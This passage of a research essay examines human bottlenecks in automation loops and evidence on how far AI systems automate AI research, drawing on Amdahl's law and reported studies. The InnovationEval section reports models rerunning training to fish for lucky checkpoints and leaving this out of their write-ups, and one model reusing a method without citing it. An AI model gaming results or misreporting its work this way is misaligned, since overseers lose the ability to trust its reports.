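In other cases the builders didn't know what mattered. One scientist realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant. The makers of one design supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found this shape impossible to machine and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. But another British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with aluminium banister rail.

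The laser builders lacked some facts because people withheld them and others because nobody knew them. Polanyi meant only the third difficulty, skill that people couldn't put into words. Collins doesn't claim that written instructions could never work. He mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, though one group's first step after reading it was to phone its authors.

Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as abilities that people can pass on in person but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words or diagrams. Automation has to wait if people haven't yet written the knowledge down, and the barrier may last if they can't, at least for machines that need written rules.

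Tacit knowledge helps explain why hand scraping resisted automation and why few craftsmen could build Ramsden's dividing engine from his published instructions. It doesn't explain why Intel needed "Copy Exactly!", because even the engineers who ran the original process didn't know which details mattered.

Collins also argues that some tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole, according to Taber's (2013) review of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. People use it to adapt their actions to the social context, which he thinks machines can't do. This is the best argument that tacit knowledge sets a lasting limit on automation. But it applies more to judging what customers want than to scraping metal, and Collins was writing before language models had learned from much of what people write.

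### A harder kind of layout

Much of the difficulty in analog chip layout is physical rather than a matter of craft skill. A digital circuit only has to distinguish a 1 from a 0, so small changes in voltage don't matter, but an analog circuit, such as a sensor amplifier, works with the exact voltage. According to *AnalogMaster* (2026), an analog circuit's performance depends on where each device sits, how heat spreads and whether the wiring is symmetrical. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *PANDA* that digital design has standard ways to hand work from one stage to the next, whereas analog designers have to keep adjusting several stages together.

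Software is now taking over this work too. According to *Simulation-Aware In-Context Policy Improvement for LLM-Aided Analog Layout Refinement* (2026), layout generators save much of the manual effort of producing a first layout that meets the factory's rules. In *LAMP* (2026), a language model chooses each placement tool as the layout develops and can return to an earlier layout.

PANDA uses a language model to coordinate analog circuit design, from choosing the circuit to routing the wires, in several hours instead of several days. The amplifier it designed met its targets for gain and stability, but resistance and capacitance from the wiring cut the bandwidth from 10.8 to 4.2 megahertz, about half the target of 8. Human designers face the same problem, so unspoken skill can't be the only reason analog layout took longer to automate.

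### A standard from outside

Maudslay and Barton needed Troughton's microscopes as an outside check, and GCC's developers keep a test suite for the same reason. The need for an outside check also explains why people had to start some of the loops. The ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica points out that somebody must have divided the first graduated instrument by hand and eye. After that, makers could copy its divisions by hand or with a machine.

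The standard can be a test or a mathematical fact instead of a person. A computer can run a compiler's test suite, and Ramsden could check his circle because its parts had to add up to 360 degrees. Even with a good standard, other steps can be hard. A chip factory can test every finished chip, yet engineers still have to find out why some fail.

Independent checks will probably remain necessary, because better tools can still pass on their faults to what they make. People have a lasting role in those checks only where their own judgement is the standard, for example when deciding whether a product suits them.

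### Who decides what a tool is for

People build these tools for human purposes, so the specification has to come from people in some way, which fits the top row of the table. PANDA's second test shows why a specification matters. The researchers asked for a comparator, a circuit that detects which of two voltages is higher, but set no numerical targets. The finished layout used 29 percent more power and took 45 percent longer to respond than the circuit had in simulations before layout. Zhang and colleagues considered this practical, but without a target they had no definite threshold for calling the circuit a failure.

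Users don't always supply the goal. In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704, partly to collect objections and further requirements. They got almost none, apparently because the customers didn't believe the compiler would work. The IBM team decided most of the specification itself.

People can keep choosing the goals for as long as the tools serve them, but this may not involve much work. Compiler writers have wanted faster programs since the 1950s, and nobody has to choose that goal again for each version. Even when the goal is clear, the rest of the work remains. Everyone in a chip factory wants more working chips, but it still takes many engineers to get them.

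### Rare failures

Designers automate what they understand and leave the rest to people. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argues that a designer who tries to get rid of the operator of an industrial plant or aircraft still leaves that person every task the designer can't work out how to automate. Usually this means watching the system and stepping in when it fails.

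Operators who no longer control a process by hand get worse at it, but they need more skill than before when they have to take over, because a failure usually means that something unusual is happening. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for how the plant was behaving, but somebody who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice. Simulators help operators practice, but they can't reproduce unknown faults.

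Monitoring is also hard because even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Asking them to write down the readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, checking those decisions is what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", because the operators can't reliably judge them.

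Bainbridge's argument fits the engineers who debug chips and Carlini's work on the AI agents' compiler, which included writing a new test whenever the agents made a new kind of mistake. It doesn't fit hand scraping, which is routine work. Rare failures aren't always left to people, either. Csmith found compiler bugs that the developers' tests had missed, and Bainbridge says that failures which develop within seconds need an automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the process.

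People tend to handle each kind of failure only until someone understands it well enough to automate the response. New kinds keep appearing, so people could keep doing this work for a long time, but only while they deal with surprises better than machines do. If people lose practice, that advantage can shrink even when the machines don't improve.

### Cost and choice

Cost can speed up automation as well as delay it. In 1954, a computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If the programmers and the computer each cost $100 and debugging took half the computer's time, programming and debugging would account for $150 of the $200, or 75 percent. If the price of the computer then halved, that share would rise to 83 percent. Backus used this argument when he proposed FORTRAN to IBM. Similarly,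 Troughton thought that people dividing scales by hand could never have supplied all the instruments that navigation and growing trade required.

In other cases, automation costs more than it saves. Bainbridge notes that some parts of a process stay manual because the product isn't valuable enough to justify automating them. That reason no longer applies once machines become cheap enough. It can't explain why people still search for the causes of defects in chip factories, since TSMC spends heavily on research and would presumably pay a great deal for a machine that could find them.

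People may also keep a step manual, or automate it, because they care who controls it. Noble argued that managers chose numerical control partly to take decisions away from machinists. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also expected the public to reject high-risk systems with no human component.

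The best explanation for the bottom row of the table is that people chose not to automate the step. A program could send a finished chip layout to the factory without human approval, but mistakes are expensive and the company wants someone to take responsibility for the decision. Since this reason doesn't depend on what machines can do, people could keep approving results indefinitely.

It does less to explain diagnosis, where engineers would often welcome more help. People who keep the right to approve a result may also be unable to judge it. Bainbridge argues that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods the person can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with, even when that is less efficient.

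## How fast can a loop run if one step stays human?

If one step in a loop stays human and always takes the same time, the loop can't run faster than that step allows, however fast machines do the rest. In practice the limit is often looser, because more people can move to the slow step or find a cheaper substitute for it. Whether the loop also speeds itself up depends instead on whether better tools help research more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it.

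### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer helps less than people expect, because part of every program has to run one step at a time. Amdahl's law, as the rule is now called, applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't.

Suppose the whole job takes one unit of time. Let *p* be the share of that time that machines can shorten, and *s* the number of times faster they make it. That part now takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

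speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 10, the job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its old time, so it runs about 5.3 times as fast. If *s* is unlimited, meaning the machines take no time at all, the 0.09 disappears and the job runs 10 times as fast, which is less than double the speed at *s* = 10.

In a repeated loop, the human share grows. Suppose each cycle starts with 8 weeks of machine work and ends with 2 weeks of human work, and the machine part halves every time:

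| Cycle | Machine work | Human work | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 20% |
| 2 | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 33% |
| 3 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 50% |
| 4 | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 67% |

After three halvings the machines are eight times as fast, but the cycle is only 3.3 times as fast. Halving the machine work again would save half a week, while halving the human work would save a week.

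Without the human step, the cycles would take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … weeks, which never adds up to more than 16, so in theory the loop could complete any number of cycles in under four months. In practice, the time the machine work takes couldn't keep halving forever. With the human step, the loop can't complete more than 26 cycles a year. That is still very fast for most technologies, so a human bottleneck doesn't guarantee slow progress.

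### When people move to the slow step

Amdahl's law gives the right answer only if the human part takes the same time as before. Suppose the 2 weeks of human work are a review by 4 people in a team of 20, and the other 16 do work that machines are taking over. If those 16 join the review and the work divides evenly, the review takes 0.4 weeks. With one week of machine work, the cycle then takes 1.4 weeks instead of 3.

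Some work doesn't divide like this. Twenty people can each check one part of a chip, but somebody still has to work out whether the parts function together.

People can also replace one input with another. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas but can afford to test only 10, so it needs a researcher with good judgement to choose them. If experiments become ten times cheaper, the laboratory can test all 100, and the researcher's judgement matters much less. Economists would call judgement and experiments substitutes in this case. Inputs are complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with engines and gearboxes. Amdahl's law treats the steps of a job as perfect complements, because it assumes that the job needs a fixed amount of each.

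The law can also be too optimistic. If machines write eight times as much code and people still review every line, the human step takes longer.

### What does eight times as much code imply?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors each added about eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued that if the new code is as good as the old, researchers' total output must have more than doubled, even if AI helped them only with code (Kwa 2026).

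The argument assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that people divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. In the simplest version,

research output = √(code × other work)

where each term is a multiple of its old level. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

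One objection is that extra code may be useless without more thinking and more experiments. Kwa replies that because researchers merged eight times as much code, either code can partly replace other work or a lot of the new code isn't worth much. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work by spending the whole day on it, so if code and other work were perfect complements, they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

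Less extreme assumptions about substitution hardly change the answer. If code and other work are fairly strong complements, the model implies that researchers code about 23 times as fast, spend only 17 percent of their time coding, and increase their output 2.7-fold. If code replaces other work quite easily, it implies that they code about 4.8 times as fast, spend 83 percent of their time coding, and increase their output 2.9-fold.

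The assumption about the value of the code is much less certain. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and output has roughly doubled. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspects that the code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. He puts the real increase nearer 2.5-fold, which would make output only 1.6 times the old level.

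People may also misjudge where to spend their time. The developers in the METR trial believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. Kwa's central estimate, after allowing for such problems, is 2.5.

Research also needs computers to run experiments. Kwa cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that overall progress rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55 if computing doesn't change. A 2.8-fold rise in output would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace.

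### The condition for acceleration

Researchers who become twice as productive may progress twice as fast for a while, then slow down because the remaining problems are harder, as Bloom and colleagues found with chips. Progress can accelerate without extra people or computers only if each gain in capability raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain.

Suppose people measure capability in points. Let *g* be the percentage by which one more point raises research output, and *h* the percentage by which it raises the amount of research needed for the next point. Then

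time for the next point = time for the last point × (1 + *h*) / (1 + *g*)

If *h* is 15 percent and *g* is 9 percent, each point takes about 5.5 percent longer than the one before, and after ten points the wait is 1.7 times as long. If *g* is 20 percent, each point takes about 4 percent less time, and after ten points the wait is about a third shorter. The wait stops growing once *g* reaches *h*.

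The figures of 15 and 9 percent come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which estimates whether AI research has reached this threshold. The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

To estimate *h*, they use algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model of a given ability takes less computing to train. They assume that efficiency has tripled every year, while research effort (mainly staff and computing for experiments) has also tripled. Keeping up the pace has therefore taken 1 percent more effort for every 1 percent gain in efficiency. One point on the index corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 15 percent, so *h* is about 15 percent.

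Their evidence for *g* is weaker. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and even that gain falls short of the threshold. METR (2026) mentions a self-reported gain of about twofold from its own survey, which would make *g* about 4 percent.

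But the result is easy to reverse. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of training, that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, *h* would be about 7 percent, so a *g* of 9 percent would be enough. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, *g* was 19 percent over those eight.

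However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise *h* unless efficiency is growing faster too.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, discussed it in a note for METR (July 2026). They think the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems a fair reading, given how imprecise the numbers are.

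Amdahl's law also limits what AI can achieve by improving only some parts of training. If two processes each use half the computing and AI reduces one to zero, efficiency only doubles. Progress could accelerate for a while, then stall because the other process hasn't improved. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, whereas spending on human researchers continued to produce improvements.

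### If no human step remains

Forethought models what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. In its model, *r* is the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output is added to the input. Input then grows by 1 percent. If doubling the input to 400 raises output to 80, output has doubled twice, so *r* is 2. Input now grows by 2 percent, so growth has sped up. If output rises only to 40, *r* is 1 and growth stays at 1 percent.

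Past improvements in software give an *r* of about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, adjusted for better capabilities and limited computing, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It puts the chance that improvements would keep accelerating at about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for chip technology alone, and 80 percent for a loop in which AI and robots build more chips. These odds leave out regulation and any other human limit, so they don't apply to a loop in which people still do a slow step.

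*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* objects that estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1 and depend on poor measures of research input and output. It is also unclear whether extra AI researchers would have to wait for computers to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used past prices and spending to estimate how well labour can replace computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

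### How much of each gain gets through?

A better model helps the next one only after people or machines have tested its ideas and built them in. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds both the delay and the losses along the way. The condition for self-amplifying progress is that *R* is greater than 1, where

*R* = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, *χ* (chi) is the share of this benefit that survives development, and *σ* (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *a* is 3, *σ* is 2 and half the benefit survives, *R* is 0.75 and the effects of a gain fade over successive cycles. If 80 percent survives, *R* is 1.2 and the effects grow, even though the AI is no better at research.

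A human step can affect the delay, *R*, or both. If it only takes time, it lengthens the delay but leaves *R* unchanged. An extra gain can grow by at most a factor of *R* in each delay, so if *R* is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the limit is 44 percent a year. If human review stretches the delay to a year, the limit falls to 20 percent. Review can stop the growth only by blocking enough useful improvements to bring *R* below 1. Rejecting bad changes doesn't do that, and good reviewers might even raise *χ* by catching faults that would have spoiled the next model.

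A company's own *R* can also understate the feedback, because improvements spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined *R* is 1.1, so a company that slows its own loop may still be part of a larger one that amplifies itself.

Burtsev's simulations start from expert surveys that put artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) at around 2050. They assume values for the strength of the feedback, the delay and the rate at which research gets harder. With weak feedback, *R* never reaches 1, but a much more capable "superintelligence" still arrives 22 years sooner than with no feedback. With the strongest feedback, the gap between the two milestones shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. These results aren't forecasts, but they show how much the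 timing depends on the unmeasured values.

| Model | Data | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Past software efficiency and research input | AI takes over software research, and each improvement takes longer than the last |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth in efficiency, staff and computing, plus index scores and an engineer survey | A controlled trial finds that one more point already raises research output by well over 15 percent |
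| Burtsev | Expert surveys for the starting timescale, with other values assumed | Measured *R* stays above 1, but the effects of gains fade from cycle to cycle |

The result in the middle row would overturn only the conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, since the equations allow for either answer.

Rapid progress alone doesn't show which of these models is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have produced that acceleration by finding a better method and buying more computers. To detect self-amplification, researchers would have to measure how much each new AI model speeds up work on the next one, but companies publish very little of the data needed to do this.

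## Which steps of AI research do AI systems now do?

AI systems now do most of the building in AI research, and they share the work of proposing experiments, measuring results and diagnosing failures. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to accept. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and most of the outside tests used its Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models.

In AI research, one turn of the loop is often a single experiment, and many experiments go into each new model. The six steps then look like this:

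| Step | What it means in AI research | Who did it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal | Pick a problem worth solving | mainly human |
| Propose a change | Design the next experiment | shared |
| Build it | Write the code and run it | mostly automated |
| Measure it | Score the result and rule out luck | shared |
| Diagnose failures | Find out whether the code or the idea is at fault | shared |
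| Approve the result | Accept the code or the finding | mainly human |

### Choosing the problem

In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that it still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested part of that judgement in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. They used the scores to build 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one. They estimate that another researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 picked it 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the test barely rules out guessing.

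An AI system can agree with researchers and still be wrong, though. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment with older models in which reviewers found a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher, which suggests that people can misjudge proposals too.

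*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same four areas went on to write. The agents were fairly good at finding the broad directions a field was taking, but fell well short on the concrete approaches. A proposal could in principle score low because it was a good idea that researchers hadn't had yet, but that seems an unlikely explanation for so many proposals.

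An agent can also choose its own research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly chose a question and carried it through to a finished paper. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard for a workshop but below that for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody checked these ratings against human decisions. People still set the research area in a sentence or two, and the kind of research that resulted depended on their wording.

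### Proposing the next experiment

AI systems do much better once somebody has defined the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap the agents could close between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60 questions in 100 right and the strong one can reach 80, closing 23 percent of the gap means getting 64.6 right, and closing 97 percent means getting 79.4 right.

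Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, designing every experiment themselves and working for 800 hours in total. Two people working a 40-hour week put in only 80 hours, so the result doesn't show that an agent does better per hour. But the agents' computing cost only about $18,000, so a company can buy a lot of competent experimenting for little money. People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models.

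Anthropic also looked at smaller decisions, using 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only what had happened up to then and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

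Claude's suggestion was better 64 percent of the time in moments when the researcher was already known to have chosen badly. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it was better only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers choose badly at one decision in five, Claude would have the better suggestion at about 29 percent of all decisions (0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 20). That is enough to make it a useful adviser, provided researchers can tell when its suggestion is better than their own choice.

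The most careful comparison at this step is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). A model or a human expert decides which experiments to run, and a separate Claude model writes all the code, so programming skill hardly matters. Models and experts get the same problem and 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia processor. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resist manipulation. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

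Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match an expert's result after 40 hours. The uncertainty range for the 2.3 figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the models' results varied enormously between tasks. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of how much of the 40 hours was used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and there is no sign that this rate is increasing. Newer models therefore reach a given result much faster, but have improved more slowly at surpassing it.

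Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. Some tuned a known recipe, and others combined or modified known parts. None contained a part that was new to the literature, but none of the human experts' submissions did either, so this result doesn't set the models apart from the experts. Forty hours on one processor is probably too little for anyone to invent much.

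### A test that needed a new idea

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which gave models far more computing and asked them to invent a new method of post-training, the training a language model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 processor-hours and no internet access. Their methods were measured against SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

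Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and after accounting for that, the figure fell to 15 percent. This gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help.

SDPO is a hard target because researchers publish the ideas that worked, and most researchers given the same task would presumably not have found this one. But a lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the shortfall, since newer models, which had probably learned about SDPO in training, still couldn't match the published result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

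### Writing the code and running it

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to the company. The share was a few percent before Anthropic released its coding tool in February 2025. Engineers still direct and review the work.

Anthropic tests every new model by having it speed up the same code for training a small AI system. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

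The trend is more informative than the number 52. If code can be made to run 52 times as fast, at least 98 percent of its running time must have been unnecessary, and nobody trains a leading model with code that inefficient. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve better shows how much well-tuned code can still be improved. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to programs and keeps the changes that score well in automatic tests. In 2025 it sped up an important calculation in Gemini's own training by 23 percent. This cut the total training time by 1 percent, so the calculation must have taken up only about 5 percent of the training. Gemini helped to train Gemini, which makes this a real loop, but one pass through it gained very little.

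More recent examples are harder to assess. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train another model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. They note that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of the models doesn't mention Sol's help. Luna is also smaller than Sol, so Sol wasn't making a more capable successor.

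In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Kirgis and colleagues also list, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system keeps the versions that do better on two sets of programming tests. No person has to review each change. But people chose the tests and fixed part of the search procedure. The agents also change only the program around the language model, not the model itself.

All this code saves less time than one might expect. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down. In a later trial (METR, 2026), developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the later trial missed the developers and tasks that would have benefited most.

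### Telling a real gain from a lucky one

A computer can easily score an experiment if someone has supplied the test. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the test from four of their tasks, so the models had to guess what the final scoring would reward and build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The models were also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because the experts had the scoring available while they worked.

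Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled the data it expected in the final test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its own training data, and its score on that data often predicted the final score poorly. The newer model was evidently better at both creating a reference standard and meeting one.

Models are still worse than human experts at deciding whether a gain is real. Training the same system twice gives slightly different scores by chance. The strongest experts in TasteVal measured this variation at the start and later ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a gain.

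In InnovationEval, Fable 5 and Sol both took advantage of the variation by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its repeats as ["purely to fish for better checkpoints"], a checkpoint being a saved version of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out entirely. Owen and Bye can't say whether this was cheating or confusion. Either way, people had to check every result by hand, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

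### Finding out what went wrong

Claude is good at diagnosing faults in software. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of two or three days. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. However, another copy of Claude judged success.

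It is harder to recognise that a research idea has failed, or that the experiment was too weak to show whether it works. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data reaching a certain kind of model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI and a separate budget for processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers on a scale of 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

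The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when rented machines kept crashing, they found the cause. This surprised the research team, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

Their first hypotheses were sensible too, and resembled the authors' early ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped them when the results were poor. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One concluded from its few failed attempts to detect the change that no such method could work. A reviewer called this inference ["a huge leap"].

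AI reviewers raised many of the same objections to the agents' drafts as the human experts did, and the agents' own reviewer rejected the work in every round. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started again with a better experiment, though each had more than half its AI budget left. So the difficulty was less in finding the faults than in judging which ones were fatal. The AI reviewers' verdicts aren't strong evidence of good judgement either, since nobody tested whether they would accept a good paper.

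Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team also says that some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. However, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Those limits may also have held Fable 5 back in InnovationEval, but they can't explain Sol's result.

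### Accepting the result

At Anthropic, Claude also reviews every proposed code change before it is merged. The company tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck now that there is so much more code. Reviewing research findings is harder to hand over to AI than reviewing code, because a misleading write-up can pass every automatic test. Whether people should keep reviewing once machines can do it well is a separate question about the choice of control points.

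### How much faster is Anthropic?

The most direct evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on models, computing and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

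Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's estimate is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

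*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who can see only released models may therefore miss part of the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration. This is a judgement, as nobody has measured how fast Anthropic would now work without AI. If Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

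Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so its conclusion is more credible than Anthropic's own would be.

Anthropic's own estimates have moved the same way. In April it said AI had not come close to doubling the pace of its research. In August it said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, ["but not yet by a factor of 2"]. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of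 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How can all of these results be true?

The failures of older models explain some of the disagreement, but Claude Opus 4.8 has both done well and failed. In TasteVal it reached 0.84 times the efficiency of the best human experts, a difference that could be due to chance. On the unpublished NeurIPS questions, it produced two papers that the experts rejected outright. Newer models also fall short on some tasks. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

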